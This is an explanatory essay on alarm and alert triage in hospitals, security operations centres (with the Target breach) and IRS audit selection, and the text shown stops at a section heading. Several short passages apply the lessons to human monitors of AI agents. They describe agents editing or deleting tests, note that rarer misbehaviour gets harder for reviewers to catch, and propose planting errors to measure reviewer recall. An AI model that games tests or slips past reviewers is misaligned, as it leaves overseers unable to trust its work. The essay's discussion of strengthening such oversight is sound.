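Removing a tier of alerts has had much weaker effects than Paterno's figures might suggest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) covers a hospital in Baltimore that stopped showing "intermediate" interaction alerts and kept the "severe" ones. Among orders that raised only one alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 in the five months before the change to 4,461 in the five months after. The share that doctors accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Doctors accepted alerts about duplicate drugs no more often than before, and alerts about allergies slightly less often.

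Cutting the number of alerts did little to help doctors recognise the ones that mattered. The rise to 3.9% may not mean that doctors were paying closer attention, because the earlier figure combined both levels, and they may have been accepting 3.9% of the severe alerts all along. The number of interaction alerts they accepted fell from 398 to 175, and some of the lost ones may have protected a patient. The remaining alerts still appeared late, when the doctor was signing a batch of orders, and alerts of different kinds shared one box in the same font and colour.

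Alert tiers are still in use, and they strongly affect whether people act on an alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one specialist hospital, found that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders, the bottom tier, stopped 1.0%.

### Who decides what is severe

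The companies that supply lists of drug interactions usually don't know the patient. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that they therefore rate each combination for a generic situation, although the real risk depends on the patient's condition and on what the drugs are meant to achieve. One expert consulted for the paper thought a combination should count as more severe when the doctor could easily prescribe something else.

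Generic ratings can fill the top tier with alerts that doctors have good reason to ignore. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital and found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Half of all the alerts were for the same combination of two types of blood thinner. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most of the overrides were sensible and the "very severe" label was wrong. But if 3.2% of all the overrides deserved a change, about 1,100 of the nearly 34,000 involved real problems.

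People who know how harmful a drug interaction is can correct the severity rating of its alert. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert panel at one medical centre that reviewed the centre's 201 most frequent interaction alerts, using package inserts and other evidence, and lowered the severity of 99 of them.

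*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that manufacturers of bedside monitors deliberately set their devices to low specificity, accepting many false alarms in order to miss fewer emergencies. Fear of blame is a likely reason, since a family can sue over an alarm that never sounded, while it is nurses who have to deal with the false ones. The Baltimore study mentions that hospitals may also worry about the legal consequences of turning alerts off.

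Sometimes the hospital, rather than the manufacturer, makes the monitors loud. UCSF had changed many of the factory settings before Drew and colleagues began counting alarms. On its monitors, a "crisis" alarm beeps continually until someone silences it, a "warning" gives two beeps, and a "message" is silent text.

| Heart rhythm | Factory setting | UCSF setting | Alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
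| Ventricular fibrillation (no effective heartbeat) | Crisis | Crisis | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (stopped heart) | Crisis | Crisis | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Crisis | Crisis | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | Message | Warning | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Message | Warning | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow rhythm) | Crisis | Warning | 1,260 | 97% |

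A UCSF nurse who answered the most alarming sound first was making a good choice. About 18% of the crisis alarms in the table were real, compared with 7% of the warnings, and the emergencies they signaled were deadlier. The sound was a useful guide because clinicians had assigned the most alarming one to the most dangerous conditions. But four-fifths of these crisis alarms were for ventricular tachycardia, and they were usually false or for episodes that ended within seconds. This made the same sound less believable when a patient's heart had stopped.

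Clinicians can also get a tier wrong, as they did with accelerated ventricular rhythm. The heart beats at a normal 50 to 100 beats a minute, but the signal for each beat starts in the wrong place. Hospitals should not treat this rhythm, according to guidelines. The alarm was silent by factory default, but UCSF had made it an audible warning, and it became the most common of the six alarms. None of the 4,361 alarms accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. After seeing the results, the hospital made the alarm silent again, which Drew and colleagues expected to remove more than 4,000 sounds a month. The clinicians had needed a count of what followed each alarm, as well as medical knowledge, to decide whether the alarm should sound.

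### Boston Medical Center turns down the sound

Boston Medical Center made the best-known attempt to cut alarms. *Sorting Sounds* (America's Essential Hospitals, 2014) reports that one of its heart units initially had 87,870 audible alarms a week among 28 monitored patients, or about 450 per patient per day. A team of clinicians and engineers identified which alarms mattered. The hospital then turned off the sound for the others and required staff to respond to every alarm that still sounded.

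The hospital also made some alarms louder. Linson (2014), in *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*, reports that only warning-level alarms had preceded life-threatening heart rhythms on the unit, so the hospital upgraded warnings to crisis alarms, which demand an immediate response. This in effect removed much of the middle tier, and staff no longer had to decide whether two beeps warranted checking on the patient.

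Audible alarms on the unit fell by 89%, to about 50 per patient per day, and the noise dropped from 90 decibels to 72. Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reports that alarms across all the hospital's medical and surgical units later fell from 1 million a week to 400,000. ECRI describes changes other than the tiers. Staff replaced the electrodes on patients' skin daily, and a nurse could adjust a patient's alarm limits once a second nurse agreed, without waiting for a doctor's order. No one can say how much of the fall each change produced.

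The hospital later noticed that a fast heartbeat set off two crisis alarms at once. After collecting data from all ten units and consulting several clinical committees, it moved one of them to the lowest level, and the number of crisis alarms fell by another 41%. Because the hospital downgraded the alarm instead of deleting it, the monitors still record it in the patient's history, and staff can check later whether it detected something the other alarm missed.

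Evidence that the quieter wards were safe is weaker. The hospital reported no incidents involving cardiac alarms after the six-week pilot. But the Joint Commission's database had only 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, so one unit would almost certainly have reported none in six weeks whatever it did. ECRI later repeated the hospital's statement that its monitored medical and surgical units had not had a single incident report or "code blue", the call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest, since the pilot. Taken literally, this would be very surprising for 310 beds over several years, so it probably refers to events linked to the alarm changes. Staff may not recognise such a link when the alarm that would have revealed it no longer sounds.

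Boston and UCSF also disagreed about the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm. Boston raised it to crisis level so that nurses would see the rhythm as it happened, while Drew and colleagues at UCSF asked why staff should hear a harsh alarm for something that needs no treatment. UCSF had the better data, having recorded no cardiac arrests from the rhythm in a month. But only 224 of its 4,361 alarms were real. Even if one real episode in 100 led to an arrest, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 224. Both teams had the medical expertise, but settling the question would take a much larger record of patient outcomes.

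### Whether fewer alarms save lives

Nobody has yet shown that managing hospital alarms better makes patients safer. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review published in August 2026, found nine studies of ways to manage alarms in intensive care. The measures mostly reduced alarms and fatigue, but the studies rarely checked how patients fared, and the review warns against treating the results as proof of safer care. The measures may still make patients safer, but deaths from missed alarms are rare enough in any one hospital that a study would need to cover many hospitals to detect a change.

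The easiest way to remove alarms is to wait briefly before sounding them. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. At UCSF, a ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. A 30-second delay would have removed more, but all the episodes that lasted that long were life-threatening, and Drew and colleagues considered the delay too extreme.

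AI filters could remove false alarms without the wait. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a review from July 2026, reports that such filters have cut false alarms for slow heartbeats in newborns by about 36% while still catching 99.2% of the real ones. That is useful but would not end alarm fatigue. If a filter did equally well on the UCSF heart-rhythm alarms, the share that were real would rise from 11% to about 16%. Filters for implanted heart recorders have removed more false alerts, between 42% and 73%, while catching at least 95.6% of the real ones, according to *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification*. Doctors usually review those recordings later, so a delayed or missed alert does less harm than it would at a bedside.

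Some reductions in false alarms come with more missed emergencies. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* simulated an alarm system on stored patient records and reduced the false-alarm rate by 38.4%, but the system missed about 15 of every 100 events it was meant to catch. The simulation also left out how nurses respond, although improving their response is the reason for reducing alarms.

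Developers also lack the records to train a filter to recognize which alarms need a response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reported in 2025 that no public dataset recorded whether an alarm had led to any treatment. A filter can learn from existing data whether the heart really was beating fast, but not whether anyone needed to act. The review of newborn monitoring found no prospective evidence that suppressing alarms with AI reduces illness, brain injury or death. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review from October 2026, describes the evidence for AI monitoring of adults as limited.

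New devices may add alarms faster than filters remove them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, published in March 2026, reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately turned the alarms off.

Hospitals use mobilisation alarms to alert staff when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. The best recent test of removing alarms is *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, a randomised trial published in December 2025 that cut back or removed these alarms and recorded what happened to patients. On wards that had used them heavily, cutting back was "non-inferior" to carrying on as before, meaning that any increase in falls was smaller than a limit the researchers had set in advance. The results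 were uncertain for removing the alarms completely and for whether the alarms prevent falls at all.

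## Security operations centres

An analyst in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for break-ins, can usually check a doubtful alarm only by looking at more records, whereas a nurse can look at the patient. A competent attacker will have tried to make those records look normal.

### An analyst's shift

The alerts come from many programs. Intrusion detection systems compare network traffic with signatures (descriptions of known attacks). Antivirus software watches individual machines, and servers and firewalls keep logs. Most centres feed all of this into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which combines related alerts into fewer alarms. For example, a SIEM might raise one alarm when a machine downloads an unknown file and then starts contacting an address abroad.

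A junior analyst picks up the alarm and tries to find out which programs were running, whether the activity is still going on, and whether that machine normally behaves this way. Many centres have a playbook, a written procedure for each type of alarm. The analyst then closes the alarm or passes it to someone more senior, and incident responders take over the cases that need a long investigation. In a company's own centre, passing on an alarm can be as simple as asking a colleague across the room. Other organisations hire an outside firm, whose analysts may have authority only to notify the customer.

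Closing an alarm means deciding that nobody needs to do anything more about it. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in Britain, about how they decide this. Some centres judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards closing alarms quickly. But analysts at outside firms said they forwarded almost anything suspicious, because a missed attack could bring a fine or make them look incompetent.

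The reason an analyst records for closing an alarm may not be reliable. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. People often recognise a familiar pattern without being able to describe it, so the employees were not necessarily guessing. But an engineer who uses the reasons in old tickets to write rules for closing alarms automatically could automate the wrong reasons.

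Many figures for alert volume come from companies that sell ways to reduce it. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams*, reports a survey of 168 people at a trade show by one such vendor, Filigran. When asked what wastes the most time, 26% said chasing false positives and low-priority alerts, which was the most common answer. This is weak evidence because trade show visitors are not a random sample and nobody measured how they spent their time.

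Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million alerts collected over four years at the security centre of a US supercomputing facility, or about 79,000 a day. The facility recorded 227 successful attacks over two decades, about 11 a year. At these rates, there was roughly one successful attack for every 2.6 million alerts, although a single attack can set off many alerts and some alerts came from real attempts that failed.

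### Correct alerts about harmless events

One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives and that staff still had to look at them. When the researchers asked what people meant by "false positive", they found two meanings.

Some alerts are ordinary false alarms. One signature looked for the words "drop table", a command that attackers use to destroy databases. A customer of the centre sold a piece of furniture with that name, and every sale set off an alert. Others are benign triggers, which are correct alerts about something harmless or something the organisation has decided to tolerate. Signatures for outdated versions of Java, a common programming platform, are usually right, but many companies run outdated Java on purpose because older software depends on it.

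Alahmadi and colleagues report that most of the 99% were benign triggers, based on the impressions of experienced staff rather than a count. If they are right, better detectors will do little to help. For example, if a centre gets 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are real attacks, 90 are false alarms and 900 are benign triggers, eliminating every false alarm would still leave 910 alarms.

| | Alarms left | Real attacks | Precision |
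|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Better signatures remove every false alarm | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Better records explain 90% of benign triggers | 190 | 10 | 5.3% |

Rewriting a signature fixes a false alarm, but a benign trigger requires either a change to the network, such as updating Java, or information that the detector did not have. One team spent hours on a surge of unusual traffic before learning that a new security tool had caused it. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team sitting next to them could not explain the traffic either. Another team investigated heavy traffic between a customer and a second company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. A third was puzzled by a customer whose network went silent on Fridays, until somebody found that Friday was not a working day there. A shared list of planned changes or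 a calendar would have quickly explained each case.

Automatically suppressing alerts based on such facts can hide an attack. If a centre stops showing alerts about one server's nightly file transfers, an attacker who copies files from that server at night will not set off an alert. An exemption is safer if it expires and covers only one machine and one behaviour.

The distinction may also explain why two studies disagree about false positives. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed people at security centres, who did not regard false positives as a major problem. In the later survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced them, and only two disagreed. People could give different answers about the same alarms if some counted only the detector's mistakes and others counted every harmless alarm.

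Many flags on AI agents are also benign triggers. For example, a monitor may correctly flag an agent for editing a test when the user had authorised the edit. As with the coding tools' permission checkers, a clear statement of what the user authorised may help more than a more capable monitor.

### The alerts at Target

In November 2013 thieves entered the network of Target, one of the largest US retailers, using login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed malware on the tills and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal data on up to 70 million customers. The majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee reconstructed the attack in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), using press reports and outside analyses, before Target had finished its own investigation.

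| Date in 2013 | What the attackers did | Warnings and response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Entered the network | |
| 15–28 November | Tested malware on a few tills | Around 28 November, Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Infected most tills and installed software on the same server to move card data out | FireEye, a malware detection system, raised urgent alerts |
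| 2–3 December | Updated that software twice and began sending data out | FireEye raised more alerts |
| 12 December | | The Justice Department told Target about suspicious card activity |
| 15 December | | Target removed the malware from nearly all its tills |

Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that a monitoring team in Bangalore saw the FireEye alert on 30 November and notified Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which did not react. There were up to five alerts, each at the top of FireEye's severity scale, according to a press article quoted in puddingebola's *Target Ignored Signs of Data Breach*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot. The first alerts came about two days before any card data left the network, so removing the malware promptly could have prevented most of the damage. FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but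 Target had turned that function off.

There is little evidence that Target was receiving too many alerts to notice the important one, though people often cite the breach as an example of this. In NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story, two outside experts said that Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day, but they were judging from their experience of FireEye and of large companies rather than from Target's records. The Senate staff said only that Target's team might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system was producing alerts often.

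Target's own account suggests that staff examined an alert and misjudged it. In *Written Testimony*, its chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), told the Senate committee that software narrowed more than a billion logged activities a day to a few hundred events, and that analysts reviewed these and opened dozens of cases for further assessment. The events they evaluated included some of the intruders' activity. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the team had decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". The admission is more believable because Target was facing lawsuits at the time, and being overwhelmed would have been a more comfortable excuse than being wrong.

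A few hundred events is also a manageable number for a company of that size. At ten minutes each, 300 would take 50 hours, or about six analyst shifts. Volume could still have done harm indirectly, if the team had learned from experience that such alerts were usually false alarms. To test that, investigators would need to know how many top-severity FireEye alerts Minneapolis had received in the previous weeks and how many had been real. Alarm fatigue is a good explanation if there were 50 a day, but a poor one if there was one a month. Neither Target nor the committee published these numbers.

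FireEye gave the malware only a generic name, "malware.binary", and the two experts told Reuters that security staff rarely get excited about alerts with so little detail. An analyst who had connected the alert with the Symantec detection on the same server would have had a much stronger case. Responsibility was also scattered. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), Mulligan said that several teams handled data security and reported to different executives.

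Reordering the queue would not have helped, because these alerts already had the highest severity grade and people had looked at them.

### Why people miss rare threats

Reviewers can miss a threat even when they look straight at it, and they miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

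The volunteers could still see the tools clearly. Wolfe's later experiments suggest that people who rarely find anything stop searching each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Haste may also explain part of the effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, although later work found that some rare targets were still hard to catch.

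Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) found a similar effect in email security. Their participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock described a "prevalence paradox" in which, as automatic defences stop more attacks, people get worse at spotting the rest.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, half of them attacks, and its staff miss attacks at the rates Wolfe measured. Without a filter, they miss 7% of the 5,000 attacks, or 350. A filter that blocks 99% of the attacks leaves 50 among 5,050 emails, so attacks are now about 1% of the emails staff see. At that rate, staff miss 30% of the 50 attacks, or 15. The filter still reduces missed attacks from 350 to 15, but a manager who assumed that staff would still miss 7% would have expected only three or four.

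A filter that removes false alarms has the opposite effect, because it raises precision. Security teams' firewalls and spam filters make attacks rarer among the things people see, while a good automated first pass through the alert queue makes them more common. Similarly, training an AI agent to misbehave less often will make its remaining misbehaviour harder for reviewers to notice, unless the monitors' precision improves as well. Low prevalence may also explain some of the misses in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, since each tester saw only one planted command in a whole session.

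Rarity can also make people readier to report a problem. In an experiment by David Levari and colleagues (2018), people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%, people began to call some purple dots blue. The effect of rarity seems to depend largely on feedback. People who learn whether each answer was right become more reluctant to report rare targets, while people who get no feedback become readier to report them. Security analysts get feedback mainly on alarms they escalate, and they usually learn that the alarm was harmless, so they seem more likely to become reluctant.

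### Planted threats

If people miss threats because they seldom see any, their employer can add fake ones. Airports have done this for more than two decades with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report the item learn at once that it was a test, and those who miss it are also notified. Supervisors receive a record of each screener's hits and misses.

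The best evidence that this can work as a remedy comes from an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2013 with 125 newly trained US airport screeners. The screeners first searched simulated bags without feedback, and no more than 5% of the bags contained threats. In the next block, half of the bags contained threats and the screeners learned the result of each search. The final block again had few threats. The screeners found more of the threats in the middle block, and in the final block they still did better than at the start. Some of that gain may have been practice, and the experiment did not show whether it would last until the end of a shift, let alone a month.

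Planted images don't guarantee a safe checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, years after planted images had become routine. At least one of those failures happened away from the X-ray screen, when a screener patted down a tester and missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back.

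In a security centre, colleagues can plant fake alerts or carry out a harmless version of an attack to see who notices, but each planted alert takes up review time. Suppose a team reviews 300 events a day, one of which is a real attack, and recognises real attacks 70% of the time, the rate Wolfe's volunteers achieved when targets were rarest. If the team gives 30 of its daily reviews to planted attacks, about one event in ten looks like a threat and, on Wolfe's figures, recognition rises to 84%. But the team then leaves 30 of the 300 genuine events, chosen at random, unread.

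| | Chance of reading the real attack | Chance of recognising it | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted attacks | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 30 planted attacks that look real | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| 30 planted attacks that analysts can easily tell apart | 90% | 70% | 63% |

The gain is small, and it turns into a loss if the fakes are easy to spot. A team with spare capacity, or one that drops only its least promising events, would do better. An analyst who believes a planted alert may also disconnect a working server, so whoever runs the test has to be ready to step in. A team that has just had several drills may assume that the next real attack is another drill.

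Planted attacks are more clearly useful for measuring recall, and planting known problems in an AI company's queue would be useful in the same way. Planting 30 attacks a day for two working weeks would give 300 results, enough to estimate the team's recall to within about four percentage points. The estimate may be too high, because real attackers usually try harder to stay hidden than a colleague running test cases.

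Many employers already run a version of this test by sending staff fake phishing emails that try to trick them into clicking a link or giving away a password. Those who fall for one usually get a short lesson. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten such emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a US hospital system. The failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among employees whose test emails came with training than among those who got none. The tests measured how easily people were fooled, but the results have to be adjusted for how convincing each email was. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by sending less convincing emails.

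In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) mention the danger of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". An organisation could look for that point by planting errors in the work of its AI agents, varying its reviewers' workload, and seeing when they begin to miss the errors. Real incidents are too rare to show this. The planted errors would need to include ones that are hard to notice, such as a deleted test.

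### What a "critical" label measures

In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of practitioners said they processed alerts by severity rating, and 58% said they relied on their knowledge of what was normal on the network. Even a new analyst can use a severity rating immediately, but the person who assigned it has usually never seen the network where the alert will appear. The rating describes how much damage that type of attack could do to a typical victim. It generally doesn't account for the chance that the alert is real, or whether the targeted machine is vulnerable. For example, an attack on Linux software can set off a critical alert when the target is a Windows machine.

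The generic labels on drug interactions have the same weakness. There are few public figures on how often each security alert label is right, because vendors assign the labels but only their customers learn the outcomes.

Better figures exist for a related score, from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above are "critical". Vendors often base an alert's severity on the CVSS score of the flaw being exploited. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns that the basic score measures severity, not risk. It has also published a comparison of flaws' scores with evidence that attackers were using them in October 2023.

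| Flaws to fix first | Share of all flaws | Share of exploited flaws included (recall) | Share that attackers exploited (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Predicted chance of exploitation of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

These figures imply that attackers were exploiting about 2.8% of all flaws. Among flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more, the share rises to 4%, so the score provides only a little information about which flaws attackers will use. The second row uses EPSS, a statistical model that FIRST also maintains, which estimates the chance that a flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days. EPSS is far more precise, though it misses over a third of the exploited flaws. The comparison also favours EPSS, because its developers trained it on the same kind of exploitation records that FIRST used to test it. In addition, the figures cover flaws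 rather than alerts, and a severity label could be a better guide to alerts than to flaws.

The label is still useful as an estimate of harm, but a team also needs the probability that an alarm is a real attack. It can estimate this from its own closed alarms by counting how often each rule led to a real attack. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed trusted alarms from rules they had written for their own network more than those from off-the-shelf signatures, probably because they already had some idea of how often their own rules were right. However, the count suffers from selective labels unless the team also opens a sample of low-severity alarms. An attacker who has learned the ranking would try to stay among those.

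## Tax audits under a fixed budget

Security teams rarely know how many attacks are among the alarms they never investigate. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same problem with tax returns it never audits, and since 2001 it has measured what it misses by auditing some returns at random. Researchers have used those random audits to work out which taxpayers the IRS would have audited under different selection rules, and how much unpaid tax those audits would have found.

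### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS receives about 150 million individual returns a year and has the staff to audit very few of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023), the IRS audited 0.89% of returns for 2010 but had audited 0.29% of those for 2019 by March 2023, after years of cuts to its enforcement budget.

Most audits are operational, meaning the IRS does them to recover unpaid tax. The agency keeps the details of its selection methods secret, but *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the main risk score. A statistical model compares each new return with returns the IRS has already audited and estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed by a significant amount. The IRS is more likely to audit returns with high scores.

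The IRS trains the risk score on a separate programme of random audits, the National Research Program. It divides taxpayers into groups by income and by the tax credits they claim, picks returns at random within each group, and checks almost every line, whereas an operational audit usually covers only a few items. Because the IRS doesn't train the score on operational audits, it avoids the selective labels problem described earlier. It also uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time.

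### Audit rates for Black taxpayers

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They had access to 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 operational audits. The IRS doesn't record race or use it to select returns for audit.

The researchers therefore had to infer race. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black, then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts someone with an 80% probability as four-fifths of a Black taxpayer and one-fifth of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates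 as the probability rises from 0% to 100%. It overstates the gap if the IRS audits people with a higher estimated probability more often than others of the same race.

The researchers tested both conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. The lower estimate implies that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others.

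Much of the gap comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which reduces the tax owed by workers on low and middle incomes. If the credit exceeds the tax they owe, the government pays them the rest. The IRS audits claimants more than most other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim. But even among claimants, the IRS audited about 3.00% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of others. This difference among claimants accounts for 70% to 73% of the overall gap in the researchers' main calculation, and for 32% to 83% under other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap.

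A computer program selects most of the claimants who are audited, without any human review. Elzayn and colleagues simulated several rules the program could follow, using data from randomly audited claimants, whose true errors they knew. Each rule selected 1.45% of claimants, the share the IRS actually audited.

| What the rule ranks claimants by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per audited return |
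|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The gap reverses when the audit rule counts all unpaid tax instead of only overclaimed credits. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not meet the eligibility rules, which leads to a large overclaimed credit. Those rules are complicated and bar people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. An audit rule that counts only overclaimed credits ranks these people too low, because most of what they owe is tax on the hidden income.

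The IRS keeps its actual rule secret, so the link between the rule's aim and the racial gap in audit rates is an inference, but the evidence for it is good. Government documents describe the main program for selecting claimants as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulated search for overclaimed credits produced almost the same audit rates as the real one. The aim explains only part of the gap, because selecting audits with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits would have produced a smaller gap. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who a child's parents are, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's name.

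Errors in this credit are also a small part of the tax that individuals underreport. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Tax Gap* (2024) gives the IRS's estimates for 2014 to 2016. Individuals underreported about $278 billion of income tax a year, including $28 billion from errors in this credit and $80 billion on the income of one-owner businesses. Yet about 40% of individual audits in recent years examined people who claimed the credit.

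### The chance of an error and the size of the debt

Even after choosing which taxes to count, an agency has to decide whether to audit the returns most likely to contain an error or those likely to bring in the most money. Suppose it has four returns to choose from and time for two audits.

| Return | Chance of an error | Tax owed if there is one | Expected tax found | Cost of audit | Expected tax per dollar of cost |
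|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $500 | $450 | $20 | $22.50 |
| B | 80% | $1,000 | $800 | $20 | $40 |
| C | 40% | $10,000 | $4,000 | $400 | $10 |
| D | 20% | $60,000 | $12,000 | $800 | $15 |

Ranking by the chance of an error selects A and B, which would bring in a total of $1,250. On average, 15% of these audits would find nothing. Ranking by expected dollars selects C and D, which would bring in $16,000, although 70% of the audits would find nothing. An agency that judged its auditors by how often they found an error would prefer A and B.

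Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, made the same comparison with real returns from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on random audits and used each model to select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years.

| Model | What it predicts | Audits that find $200 or less | Tax found per year | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, similar to the IRS's | Chance of an error | 12.8% | $6.1 billion | $0.21 billion |
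| Flexible | Chance of an error | 3.5% | $3.1 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Flexible | Dollars owed | 23.3% | $10.2 billion | $0.50 billion |

Replacing the simple model with a flexible one that predicted errors better halved the revenue. The flexible model selected the returns whose errors were easiest to predict, mostly from people on lower-middle and middle incomes. It selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, even though the random audits showed that errors became larger and more common as income rose. When Black and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict dollars, it selected many more high earners and found over three times as much tax.

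Elzayn and colleagues looked for evidence that the racial gap came from the choice between targeting the chance of an error and targeting the dollars overclaimed, and found none. The gap depended on whether the rule counted all unpaid tax or only credits.

The cost of each audit can reverse the order again. In the example, $800 pays for one audit like D, which finds $12,000 on average, or 40 audits like B, which find $32,000 in total. Black and colleagues found that audits of the top tenth of earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When they fixed the budget in dollars and ranked taxpayers by tax found per dollar spent, all their models selected lower-income people almost exclusively.

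That ranking is the tax version of harm averted per unit of review time. Its result here depends heavily on how the IRS audits poorer people, which is usually by mail, with silence treated as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of people who claimed the credit, in which up to 75% ended in a finding against the taxpayer because the letter came back undelivered, nobody answered, or the answer was insufficient. Some of those people were probably entitled to the money, but the calculation counts all of it as recovered tax. A review team would make the same mistake if it counted a flag as a real problem whenever the agent's owner failed to answer it.

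The ranking also leaves out the harm audits do to taxpayers. The IRS generally holds back a refund while it audits the claim, and some families need that money for rent or food. The Congressional Research Service notes that people who have been audited are less likely to claim the credit in later years, even if the audit found they had done nothing wrong.

### What the IRS has changed

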